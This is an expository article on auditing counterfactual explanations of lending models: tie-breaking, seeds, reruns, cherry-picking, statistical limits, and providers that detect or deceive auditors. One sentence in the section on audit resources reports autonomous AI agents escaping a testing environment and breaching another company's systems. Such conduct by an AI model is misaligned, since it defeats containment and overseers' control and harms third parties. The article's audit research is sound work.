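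Artelt and colleagues suggest giving up on the "best" counterfactual and accepting any with reasonable properties. That may be fine when the provider is cooperative, but it would give the provider back the discretion that a canonical counterfactual is supposed to remove. They also mention that some applications might need exact explanations and so could not use every type of model. That restriction seems acceptable for lending, since tree ensembles are among the best predictors on tabular data. If a search runs out of time, constraint and integer programming solvers can report the best answer found and a proven limit on how far it is from the optimum, and a regulator could require the bank to disclose both.

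### Breaking ties

Several counterfactuals can tie for closest. Khouna, Vidal and Ferry note that ties arise especially when distance is the sum of the changes or the largest single change. In the other study by Khouna's group, two exact solvers minimised the same distance on the German Credit data, but 68% of one solver's answers and 72% of the other's passed a plausibility test. The solvers probably sometimes returned different optima, though numerical differences may also have contributed.

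Ties are far more common when the rule counts changed features. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sparsest counterfactual for each of their 3,755 boosted-tree predictions, with a limit of five minutes per case, and the program finished in 3,327 cases. The number of tied answers ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. Many of the tied answers differ only in how far one feature moves, since raising income to any accepted interval counts as one change. A rule that then prefers the smallest change would eliminate most of those ties.

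A regulator can eliminate the rest by adding criteria until none are left. For example, the rule could prefer the fewest changed features, then the smallest total change on a fixed scale, then the feature that comes first in a published list, then the lowest value. With finitely many values, this always selects exactly one counterfactual. For the freezing reader, "hot" and "skiing" tie on sparsity, and a list that starts with temperature selects "hot". (Amgoud and Cooper list only "hot" as her sparsest counterfactual, but skiing also meets their definition.)

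Hinns and colleagues mention the simpler option of taking whichever tied candidate the program finds first. This would work poorly across providers because the order depends on the solver and its version, and a solver that runs on several processor threads may produce a different order from one run to the next.

A published list of features can also replace the distance measure. Ignatiev and colleagues use a procedure that starts by allowing every feature to change. It then goes through the list one feature at a time, using an exact solver to check whether the decision could still change if that feature kept its original value. If so, the feature stays fixed from then on. The features still allowed to change at the end form a minimal set, meaning that changing only some of them would not change the decision. Each check has a yes or no answer, so any correct solver will produce the same set.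 A separate rule is still needed to choose the new values of those features.

The order of the list strongly affects which features the procedure reports. Suppose changing gender alone would have reversed a refusal. If the procedure tests gender last, it will fix every other feature first and report gender. If it tests gender first, it will drop gender whenever some combination of other changes is enough. A regulator who wants explanations to expose discrimination should therefore put protected features at the end.

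This procedure took a median of half a second for boosted trees, and it finished on all 3,755 predictions. But a minimal set does not always have the fewest features. DiCE, a heuristic method, changed fewer features in about 13% of the comparisons on boosted trees and 20% of those on neural networks.

### Fixing the seeds instead

For a model too large for exact search, a regulator could define the canonical counterfactual as the output of a particular program. The regulator would specify the software version, the search budget and a set of random seeds, and the bank would have to run the program with every seed. The answer would then be reproducible, but it would be canonical only relative to that program, and a better search might find a closer counterfactual.

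The rule must also specify how to combine the runs. Returning the top-ranked result is simple and becomes more reliable with more seeds. If each run independently had a 20% chance of finding the best counterfactual, twenty runs would miss it about 1% of the time. Averaging the results is a bad idea because the model can still refuse the average of two valid counterfactuals, and job types can't be averaged.

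Another possibility is the medoid, the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others. Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, suggests it for a related problem, in which several models predict about equally well. The method keeps each counterfactual that cannot be improved for one model without becoming worse for another, and the user can then pick the most central of these as a safe choice. If the candidates came from runs with different seeds, the medoid would always be a real candidate, but it would favour typical results. If one run in ten produced a counterfactual that changed only gender, the medoid would probably be a different one, whereas a sparsity ranking would put the gender counterfactual first.

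### Giving all of them

A provider that returns every closest counterfactual needs no tie-breaking rule, because there is only one such set. Ignatiev and colleagues define such an explanation as a list of alternatives joined by "or". For the freezing reader, the list would be "if it had been hot, or if you had preferred skiing". An applicant who received the complete list could use one entry to improve her chances and another to contest the decision.

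The list can have too many entries. Nineteen is already a lot to read, and in 428 cases, or 11%, the program could not finish the list in five minutes. Worse cases are easy to construct. If a model accepts anyone who meets at least ten of twenty conditions, an applicant who meets none has 184,756 sparsest counterfactuals, one for each choice of ten. A person would summarise them as "meet any ten", but finding the shortest equivalent list of alternatives is, as far as anyone knows, harder than the NP-complete problems above. Listing counterfactuals can also be hard when finding one is easy. For monotonic models, the survey by Artelt and colleagues classifies finding a single counterfactual as polynomial and enumerating them as NP-complete. For single decision trees, both are polynomial.

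Ignatiev and colleagues offer a shorter alternative that states one set of changes and the features that must stay the same. In the lender example, this would be "you would have been accepted with a mortgage, provided you still had no car loan". Any feature the statement leaves out can vary without affecting the result. These statements are still longer than ordinary counterfactuals. For boosted trees, the median explanation changed one feature and held seven others fixed.

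### Answers that do not last

A counterfactual chosen only because it is the closest may be of little use to the applicant, even if it is perfectly defined. Minimising distance tends to put the counterfactual just across the decision boundary, where, as Bilkhoo and colleagues note, it can resemble an adversarial example, a slight alteration that changes a model's output without a good reason. When Khouna, Emine and colleagues checked their closest counterfactuals with an outlier detector, the share that looked plausible ranged from 18% to 96% across the ten data sets. Building the plausibility test into the search raised the share to 100% and the median times to between 9 and 43 seconds. In theory the search can take even longer, because with a complicated enough plausibility test the problem becomes NP-complete even for a linear classifier.

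Small differences between applicants can also produce very different explanations. In the five-candidate loan example, the applicant was 30, and the distance rule selected the explanation about a permanent job (1.025) over the one about gender (1.044). Suppose an otherwise identical applicant is 29, with the same two explanations available and the scale fixed. The job explanation now requires her to be two years older instead of one, which raises its distance to 1.082, so the rule selects the gender explanation. The rule has been applied correctly to both women, but they would find that hard to believe if they compared their letters.

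A canonical rule also can't remove the differences between equally accurate models, because it selects an answer only after someone has chosen the model. In an example from Kinjo, one such model requires a £5,000 raise and another requires £15,000. Kinjo also describes an applicant who aims for a £5,000 raise and gets £4,800. If the £5,000 answer were exactly on the decision boundary, she would still be rejected.

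Retraining is the most serious case for someone who acts on an explanation. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) describe an applicant who works on her credit rating while the bank updates its model. The bank then refuses her again under the new model. They prove that, for neural networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any parameter change within a given limit would invalidate a counterfactual. Their method instead samples possible updates and gives a probabilistic bound on how large a change the counterfactual can withstand.

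None of this prevents an audit as long as the bank keeps the old model and the applicant's exact data, because the rule will still produce the same counterfactual from them. To protect the applicant, the rule could require counterfactuals to clear the decision boundary by a fixed margin, though she would then have to make larger changes. It could also require the bank to honour an explanation for a set period, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes in that time gets the loan whatever the current model predicts.

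## What can an auditor establish by rerunning the procedure?

An auditor has to check that the applicant got the explanation the rule selects, whether the bank follows its own disclosed rule or a regulator's canonical one. The obvious way is to rerun the procedure. How much this proves depends on what the bank gives the auditor and on what the bank did before it wrote the procedure down.

### What the auditor gets to see

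Hinns and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor knows about the models, the explanation methods and the utility. Each of these can be real (what the provider used), stated (what the provider says it used) or estimated (what the auditor has to reconstruct).

| Scenario | Models | Methods | Utility | The auditor's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | real | real | real | None, since only the provider is in this position |
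| Best practice | stated | stated | stated | Rerun the full code with the stated seeds |
| Private model | estimated | stated | stated | Query the model, or build a substitute from its predictions |
| No model seed | estimated | stated | stated | Allow for every model the training code could produce |
| No search seed | stated | estimated | stated | Allow for every result the method could return |
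| No utility seed | stated | stated | estimated | Allow for variation in the ranking itself |
| Explanations only | estimated | estimated | estimated | Infer everything from the explanations |

Best practice counts as full access and the next four scenarios as partial access. In the last scenario, the auditor has nothing to rerun. A utility needs a seed if it has its own random component, such as a plausibility score from a small trained neural network.

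Even under best practice, the auditor has to trust the provider's account of what it used. The model file, for instance, may differ from what the training code produces. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited the internal values of boosted trees by hand to reverse the decision about one chosen person without changing the other scored predictions. This worked for all but one person in the validation data of four data sets, and the model's error score stayed within 1% of the original. Neither querying such a model nor recomputing an explanation from it reveals the edit. To detect it, the auditor has to retrain the model from the original data and code, so full access should include both.

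Auditors also need time and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the debate about access has neglected data and computation, which determine how much an auditor can test and how confident she can be in the findings. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices.

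### Ten seeds, two stated rules

Hinns and colleagues staged two audits with full access on the Adult income data. The provider has one random forest with a fixed seed. It runs the random search of DiCE with ten seeds, which gives ten candidates per case. In both audits, it secretly avoids candidates that change sex, relationship or marital status, by giving them such a low utility that any other candidate wins. (In the first audit, the printed formula has the sign the wrong way round and would reward these candidates.)

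In the first audit, the provider says it ranks by straight-line distance. The auditor reruns all ten seeds for the first ten test cases and finds that some of the reported explanations are not the closest candidates. Distances rarely tie, so the auditor can detect the substitution whenever the closest candidate changes one of the three features. Otherwise, the secret rule and the stated rule select the same explanation.

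In the second audit, the provider says it ranks candidates by sparsity. In the first ten cases, every reported explanation changes as few features as the best candidate, so the auditor finds no discrepancy. In the first 100 cases, she finds eight explanations that change more features than necessary. A random sample of ten of those 100 cases would contain none of the eight about 42% of the time.

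The selection is harder to detect with sparsity because sparsity takes only a few whole-number values. Several of the ten candidates often share the lowest value, and the provider can choose one that leaves sex out. The auditor in this example compares only scores, so a swap between tied candidates goes unnoticed. But the tie-breaking rule is part of the ranking, so a tied candidate that loses the tie-break is also cherry-picked. If the provider had stated beforehand that ties go to the lowest-numbered seed, the auditor could have detected every substitution by comparing the explanations themselves. The second audit therefore seems to me a better argument for setting the tie-breaking rule in advance than against recomputation.

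In these audits, the provider's secret rule gives the same low utility to every candidate that changes a forbidden feature, so if all ten do, the rule does not favor the sparsest. A more careful provider would follow the stated rule in such cases and might leave fewer than eight discrepancies.

### When the seeds are missing

If the provider shares its code but not its seeds, the auditor no longer has a short list of candidates to compare. She might instead ask whether the reported explanations are worse than those the method usually produces. To test whether that would work, Hinns and colleagues varied the seed of the random forest 50 times and, separately, the seed of the DiCE search 50 times. They ran each version once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive ones closed, for a total of 200 runs over the same 500 test cases.

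Pairing the runs by seed gives 100 comparisons. In 25 of them, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. So a provider that hides sensitive features can score better on sparsity than one that hides nothing.

An exact search could never give this result. Forbidding some changes only removes candidates, so the sparsest remaining counterfactual cannot be sparser than the sparsest one overall. The random search in DiCE comes with no such guarantee. Hinns and colleagues describe it as returning the first valid counterfactual it finds, but the published source code is looser than that:

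1. The program makes 1,000 copies of the person's record. In each copy, it picks one feature at random and gives it a random value.
2. It puts the copies that now get the other prediction into a pool.
3. It picks a feature at random in every copy again, so most copies now differ from the original in two features, and adds the new successes to the pool. It always does this second round, even if the first one succeeded.
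4. If the pool is still too small, it continues with further rounds.
5. It draws the explanation at random from the pool, and can then shrink the changes to numerical features.

The program can therefore draw a counterfactual that changes two features even when the pool contains one that changes only one. Closing some features can make a one-feature counterfactual more likely to be drawn. With twelve features open, each gets about 83 of the 1,000 copies per round, and with nine open, about 111. If changing one of those nine alone can reverse the prediction, the program will find more one-feature counterfactuals. Shortening the list of features also changes the random choices that the same seed produces, so the two runs in a pair are different searches.

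The restriction did have an effect, since the restricted run was sparser in a quarter of the pairs and would have been expected to be sparser in about half if the restriction made no difference. But a real auditor sees only one run, with an unknown seed, and has no unrestricted run to compare it with. Proximity and plausibility were similarly sensitive to the seeds. Changing the search seed mattered more than changing the model seed, and switching between DiCE's search methods mattered more than changing the seed of its random search.

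Measuring this variability takes fairly few runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability estimates for DiCE and two other explanation methods depend little on the number of runs. An auditor can use the measured variability to judge how far to rely on a quality score, but not to establish whether the provider discarded anything.

The experiments cover one data set, one kind of model and one program with an unusually loose search. The code is public, but nobody seems to have replicated the experiments yet. The results of a method that optimised harder would vary less between seeds, and quality scores might then work better as a detector.

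### A matching rerun and what it leaves open

If an auditor reruns the stated procedure and gets the reported explanation, she knows that the procedure can produce it. She still doesn't know whether the provider made other runs, or whether the procedure is a good way to choose an explanation.

Suppose a bank wants to keep gender out of a letter to an applicant, and 30% of DiCE runs for this applicant produce an explanation that doesn't mention it. The bank reruns the program until it gets such an explanation, which takes three or four attempts on average, and then reports the seed that worked. The auditor reruns DiCE with that seed and gets the same explanation. This is another case of omittance, except that the provider hides the discarded runs instead of its real utility.

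The bank would find this harder if it had to use one seed for all its applicants. With ten applicants and the same odds for each, only about one seed in 170,000 would keep gender out of all ten letters. The bank could still choose a seed that keeps gender out of the letters to the few applicants it expects to complain.

A provider can search through models in the same way. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, study analysts who try many defensible models until one gives the explanation they want, and call this "lying through omission". They used automated model-building software on 23 data sets to look for models in which the feature that SHAP ranked as most important for a baseline model fell out of the top three. On about a third of the data sets, an hour of searching produced no such model that was also more accurate than the baseline. On a similar share, almost every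 more accurate model met this condition. On the susceptible data sets, a search for both accuracy and the wanted explanation took six minutes on average to find a suitable model. If the analyst shares the code and seeds for that model, an auditor can reproduce the explanation without learning about the other models the analyst tried.

Chou and colleagues set out which audits would catch such a search. They fitted about 2,400 to 2,800 models per data set and looked for ones that scored within 1% of a reference model but reversed its decision about a particular person. Such a model existed for 4.6% of people in the Adult data and 48.5% in the German Credit data. Retraining the chosen model from the disclosed data and code exposes edits made by hand, but it does not expose a selective search, because the developer did train the model that way and the auditor will get the same one.

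According to Chou and colleagues, pre-registration exposes the developer's search through models. The developer commits beforehand to a plan for which models to try and how to choose between them, and the auditor can then check whether the disclosed model came from that plan. They studied reversed decisions, but counterfactuals raise the same problem because the auditor again reruns a procedure that the provider may have written down after seeing the results. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards for high-stakes models and found no setting that requires pre-registration.

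They concede that pre-registration fits one-off analyses better than models that a firm keeps updating. For models that change, they recommend keeping dated versions so that an auditor can judge a contested decision using the version that produced it.

A rerun can't establish whether the specification is good, a question Hinns and colleagues leave to each domain. They point out, for example, that straight-line distance on features rescaled to run from 0 to 1 favours changes to numerical values over changes to categories. A rerun reproduces this bias exactly. The auditor can see it in the specification and object, but her objection rests on a judgement about what applicants need to know.

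### Proving a breach and proving compliance

An auditor can prove that a provider cherry-picked by finding one admissible candidate that ranks above the reported explanation. The search may be long, but anyone can check the result immediately. She can clear the provider only by showing that no such candidate exists, which in the worst case means examining every admissible candidate.

The size of that space depends on how the provider words its rule. If the rule is "the closest result from seeds 1 to 10", an auditor can confirm or refute that the provider followed it with ten runs. A closer counterfactual from an eleventh seed would not show a violation, because the rule doesn't cover that seed. If the rule says only "the closest result from DiCE", the space includes every seed. The random number generator DiCE uses accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, so at a tenth of a second per run, one computer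 would need more than 13 years to check a single applicant.

Hinns and colleagues compare this open-ended case to the halting problem, reasoning that another run of a random method could always return something new. The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. The comparison seems too strong. Every run of DiCE finishes, and, as Hinns and colleagues note, computers store numbers with finite precision, so the set of different explanations is typically finite. With enough time, an auditor could go through all of them, whereas no amount of time makes the halting problem solvable in general.

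According to the hardness results that Artelt and colleagues collected, ruling out a closer counterfactual is possible for many kinds of model but may take impractically long in the worst case.

In practice, an auditor who samples seeds at random never knows whether her search is complete. If she tries 1,000 fresh seeds and finds nothing better than the reported explanation, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of seeds would give something better. But if one seed in 10,000 would, she had a 90% chance of missing it.

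An exact solver does reach such a point. Khouna and colleagues' constraint program took a median of 4.62 seconds per case on the Adult data, and at that speed checking 500 cases would take about forty minutes. Across all ten of their data sets, it finished more than 99% of searches within the fifteen-minute limit.

An auditor can use a proof of optimality only if the rule names an objective, such as "the closest counterfactual", rather than the output of a heuristic program. Discarded runs then don't matter, because none could have beaten a proven optimum. The auditor can clear the provider for a given model and rule without knowing how often it ran its software, but she still can't tell whether the provider tried other models or distances first.

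An honest bank that kept using a heuristic search would sometimes break such a rule by accident. An auditor with an exact solver could not tell these accidents from cherry-picking, so both the bank and the auditor would need exact solvers.

### Recommendations for each party

Hinns and colleagues want developers of explanation software to give users full control over seeds and to remove hidden sources of randomness. DiCE's code contains one such source. The program uses two random number generators, one of which picks the features to change and draws the final explanation. DiCE passes the user's seed to that generator only when it generates values for a numerical feature. If a bank allows only categorical features to change, the generator stays unseeded unless the bank seeds it separately. An honest bank could then state its seed correctly and still fail a rerun.

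Providers should make their explanations strictly reproducible and disclose the complete specification. Auditors should rerun the declared procedure, then vary the seeds and other parts of the specification to see how much the result changes. This second test gives some protection against hidden runs. If nearly every seed leads to the same explanation, the provider had little to gain from trying many. If only one seed in fifty produces the reported explanation, the auditor has good reason to ask how the provider came to use it, although this doesn't prove anything.

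Hinns and colleagues advise regulators to agree on specifications sector by sector. In banking, for example, a shared standard could cover the utility, the permitted changes, the classes of model, the counterfactual methods and the form of reporting. They do not think any sector has a uniquely correct specification, but they favour a common one because once it settles a choice, a provider can no longer make that choice privately after seeing the results.

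## What can be checked from decisions and explanations alone?

Most people who doubt an explanation cannot rerun the method that produced it. A refused applicant has only her own data, the decision and the letter explaining it. She can compare letters with other applicants, and a journalist or consumer group can collect hundreds, but none of them can see the model, the method or the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues call this explanation-only access and consider detecting cherry-picking this way infeasible in almost all realistic settings.

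A person cannot detect a dishonest provider from a single decision and its explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives another reason. In the paper, the provider decides with a discriminatory model, then builds a second model that ignores the protected features but reaches the same decision about this one person, and explains the second model instead. Such a model always exists, so the person can't tell the explanation from an honest one. To expose the provider, someone has to find two people who match on every permitted feature but got different decisions.

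Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and swapped protected features between 50 real profiles. Swapping employment, age, foreigner status, sex and marital status together changed the decision in 4.25% of tests, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. If the tests are independent, an auditor would need about 110 tests in the first case and 1,700 in the second for a 99% chance of finding a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, 160 and 2,555. An auditor who can submit invented profiles could run that many tests, unless the provider limits queries. A group that only compares letters would have to find the pair among its own members.

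### How many explanations a statistical check needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many explanations a group must pool to judge whether the explanations describe the model at all. Their auditor receives randomly drawn cases, each with its decision and explanation, and cannot ask about others. An explanation of case x consists of a region R_x around x and a simple classifier g_x meant to imitate the model f inside that region. One example is "We refuse everyone who earns under €30,000 and has a temporary job." The definition covers the popular methods LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, and Anchors, which names a region where the decision mostly stays the same. It does not cover SHAP.

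The local loss is how often the explanation is wrong within its own region:

L(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R_x )

The auditor picks a threshold γ and tries to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest probability mass of any region. If λ is 0.001, the smallest region contains one person in a thousand.

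An invented example shows why λ matters. One provider's explanations are wrong 20% of the time in half of the regions and never in the rest. Another provider's are wrong 10% of the time in every region. With a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is 50% for the first provider and zero for the second. But an auditor with only one case per region sees a 10% error rate from both. With two cases from the same region, she can start to tell the providers apart, because both cases are errors 2% of the time for the first provider and 1% for the second.

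Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses a more elaborate version of this trick. If the auditor may be off by only 1%, both in the threshold and in the estimate, their construction hides the difference until some region contains at least 24 cases. In general, if ε is the larger of these two tolerances, then for any auditor there is a model and a set of explanations that she will misjudge with a probability of at least one third if she has no more than

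1 / (2592 · ε · λ^(1−8ε))

cases. For small ε, the requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

They also give an example in which λ has to be tiny. The data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the other on the middle one. A linear rule can't follow the curvature across a large region. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation therefore either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features (the proof assumes at least five). The table gives the lower bound for a coverage of 3^(1−d), with tolerances of 1%.

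| Features | Largest share of the population covered | Cases that can still be too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 340 |
| 14 | 1 in 1.6 million | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 8.4 million |

The last column only indicates the scale, because the lower bound uses box-shaped regions with a constant decision, whereas the spheres use balls with a linear rule. For comparison, the German Credit data set describes 1,000 people.

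Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove an upper bound. A simple auditor that tests some of the explanations against the remaining cases succeeds with a number of cases that, apart from logarithmic factors, grows as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the tolerance in the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance in the estimate. The two bounds nearly match in how they depend on λ, but their constants are far apart. With γ at 0.3 and tolerances of 1%, this auditor wants about 600,000 cases inside each region it tests.

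The lower bound is for the worst case, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. For complex data with many features, they conclude that users who pool their explanations can never guarantee that a provider is trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model might be able to. Passing their check would show only that the explanations match the model.

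### What carries over to counterfactuals

The theorem covers local surrogate explanations, which replace the model with a simpler one around the case. A counterfactual is a claim about a single profile, so the theorem does not apply to checking whether it is true. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) point out in *XAudit* that an auditor can submit the changed profile and see whether the decision changes. This takes one query, regardless of the number of features. A group that cannot submit queries can check the claim only if it has a member with exactly the profile in the letter.

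Ranking is harder to check because a claim about rank does describe a region. If a bank says e is the closest counterfactual for x, it implies that every profile closer to x than e gets the same decision as x. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's terms, the region is a ball around x, the simple classifier is "refuse", and the local loss must be exactly zero. If the bank ranks by sparsity, the region contains every profile that differs from x in fewer features than e does.

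To refute a claim about distance, a group needs an accepted applicant who is closer to x than e is. In the five-candidate loan example, suppose the bank tells the woman of 30 with €25,000 and a temporary job that she needs a permanent job, €1,000 more and another year of age. If the group finds another woman of 30 with a temporary job whom the same model accepted on €25,500, the bank did not give the closest counterfactual. However, accepted applicants have little reason to join a group of people with complaints. If one in 100,000 applicants provides such a counterexample, a random group needs about 300,000 members for a 95% chance of including one. Even if the group finds none, a closer counterfactual may still exist, because its profile may not belong to any real person.

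An auditor who can query the model doesn't need real witnesses. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling random points inside the ball and shrinking the ball whenever one of them gets the other decision, but warn that this may not always work well. Sampling is less likely to reveal a closer counterfactual when the difference in distance is small. With 20 continuous features and a flat decision boundary, about one random point in 130 reveals one if the closest counterfactual is half as far away as the reported one, but only about one in 400 million does if it is 10% closer. In the loan example, the explanation about gender and the one about a permanent job differed in distance by 2%.

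Linear models are an exception, because the shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the changes in the closest counterfactual are proportional to the model's weights. Yadav and colleagues prove that a single truthful counterfactual then shows whether the model uses a given feature. If the model is linear, all features are continuous and the bank always gives the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance, the changes in every letter must be in the same proportions. If two applicants' letters show different proportions, the bank has either broken its rule or misdescribed its model.

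### Letters that no single model could have produced

Hinns and colleagues prove two propositions about explanation-only access. The first is that cherry-picking is undetectable if the model, the method and the utility are all unrestricted. For any explanation, some combination of model and method would return it, so the admissible space contains every conceivable explanation, and in general no procedure can rule out that one of them ranks higher than the one provided.

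The proposition also depends on leaving the utility open. If the group knew that the bank ranked explanations by distance but still placed no limits on the models and methods, almost every letter would count as cherry-picked, because some conceivable model would have accepted the applicant for one more euro. The result therefore seems to show less about the evidence in the letters than about the definition, which has little meaning until someone limits the models and methods.

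The second proposition applies when the provider has stated its model class. It relies on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a model class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no decisions. If the letters together imply behaviour that requires a higher VC dimension than the stated class has, Hinns and colleagues conclude that at least one letter cannot have come from the stated specification.

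Their example is a model with two features, income and gender, that accepts people of one gender only above €50,000 and people of the other only up to €50,000. This is an exclusive-or rule, which no linear model can represent. Two letters are enough to show that the model is not linear. Suppose the bank refuses a woman on €40,000 and tells her it would have accepted her on €60,000. It also refuses a man on €60,000 and tells him it would have accepted him on €40,000. A linear model would need a positive weight on income to match the woman's letter and a negative one to match the man's. If the bank says it uses logistic regression, these letters cannot both be true of one model.

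The group found this contradiction without calculating a VC dimension, by checking whether any model in the stated class fits all the decisions that the letters imply. This test is sharper than comparing VC dimensions. A class containing only the exclusive-or rule fits the four decisions even though its VC dimension is zero, so a high dimension is not strictly required. Linear models with 20 features have a VC dimension of 21, but three decisions can rule them all out. For example, no linear model fits if three applicants differ only in income and the bank refuses those on €30,000 and €50,000 but accepts the one on €40,000.

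For linear models, a computer can run this test quickly as a linear program, even on thousands of letters. The test has almost no power against very flexible models, which can fit any set of decisions that doesn't contradict itself. A failure may also be innocent if the bank updated its model between letters, so the group needs the letters' dates. Passing the test doesn't rule out cherry-picking, because the bank can select among explanations that are all true of one model.

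### Providers that recognise the auditor

An auditor who queries the model learns what customers are told only if the provider gives auditors and customers the same answers. Yadav and colleagues state that if every answer the auditor receives comes from a different model than the one used for customers, the auditor cannot detect this. They suggest that the provider could give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's queries.

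A provider can also switch models query by query. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that pairs a biased model with a detector for auditors' queries, which look unlike the training data. When the detector flags a query, an innocuous model answers it, so the LIME and SHAP explanations make the system look fair. An auditor who tests counterfactuals may face the same problem, since a real profile with one feature changed can also look unusual.

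A provider that knows which cases the auditor checked can also change its behaviour everywhere else. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness this allows, measured by the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The company must keep its decisions on the B audited cases but can change all the others. To widen the gap, it accepts refused members of the favoured group and refuses accepted members of the other. If there are N such people and the larger group has s members, then even the best choice of audited cases lets a company with an unrestricted choice of models widen the gap by at least

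(N − B) / s.

For example, if two groups have 500 members each and half of each group is accepted, N is 500. After an audit of 100 cases, the company can widen the gap from zero to 80 percentage points. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, larger audits reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it.

An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations can't easily make up for the lack of access to the model's internals by making more queries. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* includes a test in which a developer sometimes reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. Across 1,500 small classifiers, access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting these substitutions, whereas data and computing power mattered more for estimating fairness.

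### Hiding which cases the auditor checks

An auditor can also conceal her questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what came up.

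In their study of fairness audits, the provider leaves its deployed model unchanged but falsifies some of the answers it gives the auditor, so that the gap between two groups' acceptance rates appears to be within the permitted limit. A few false answers can be enough. With 400 audited cases split evenly between the groups, two false answers reduce the measured gap by one percentage point.

The auditor's defence is to include k cases, called canaries, whose true answers she already knows. If the provider falsifies m of the n answers, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised, she catches it with probability

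1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k.

Godinot and colleagues designed their protocol to force the provider to falsify more answers. The provider and auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider answers all of them and sends a cryptographic digest that prevents later changes. The auditor then draws a random sample and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a technique that keeps the provider from learning which entries she reads. Retrieval is fast enough to use, taking about 28 milliseconds for a query to a 128 MiB database and 3.6 seconds for one of 8 GiB.

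They calculated the effect in seven settings from three data sets, for a provider that wants to hide half of its unfairness. The table shows one setting from each data set, with 50 canaries.

| Data and protected feature | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
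| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement probably overstates the benefit of hiding the sample. The provider falsifies four times as many answers, but the candidate set is twice as large as the audit sample, so the share of false answers only doubles. It doubles because the provider is assumed to remove the whole gap instead of half. Godinot and colleagues derive how many false answers are enough to pass with 80% probability, using a cautious allowance for sampling error. That allowance exceeds the permitted gap in all seven settings, so they assume complete removal instead. A provider willing to accept more risk could falsify fewer answers and be harder to catch.

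Applied to explanations, the same protocol would require a bank to produce one for every case in a large set before the auditor secretly opened some of them. The bank could then no longer follow its ranking rule only in the cases it expected her to check. Letters that applicants had already received could serve as the canaries. Suppose the bank cherry-picks the explanations in 8% of its letters and substitutes the correct ones for the audit. If it doesn't know which applicants have shared their letters, 20 randomly chosen letters would have an 81% chance of exposing it, and 50 would have a 98% chance. If it repeats the cherry-picked explanations instead, the letters will match, but an auditor with full access can find the breach by recomputing the explanations.

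Applicants who have complained publicly make poor canaries, because the bank can guess that the auditor has their letters. The protocol also can't stop a bank from behaving well on the whole candidate set and differently towards everyone else. Preventing that would require a proof that the bank used the same model for everyone.

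## Which explanations should be checked when only some can be?

An auditor with full access could recompute every explanation a bank sends, but she will usually have time for only a few. In the staged audit on the Adult income data where the provider claimed to rank by sparsity, eight of the first 100 explanations changed more features than necessary. If 8% of a bank's explanations deviate like this, ten random checks have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10) of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 36 checks, or many more if deviations are rarer.

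| Share of explanations that deviate | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9 | 36 |
| 4% | 17 | 74 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The number of checks the auditor needs hardly depends on how many letters the bank has sent. At the 8% rate, she needs 36 checks if the bank has sent a million letters and 31 if it has sent 100.

The arithmetic assumes that the auditor draws the cases at random after the bank has fixed its explanations. It also counts only deviations that recomputation can reveal. If the bank hides half of its deviations among ties that its rule doesn't break, the detectable rate falls from 8% to 4%, and the auditor needs 74 checks instead of 36. Finding one breach in 36 checks gives little information about how common breaches are, because it is compatible with any rate from 0.07% to 14.5% at 95% confidence.

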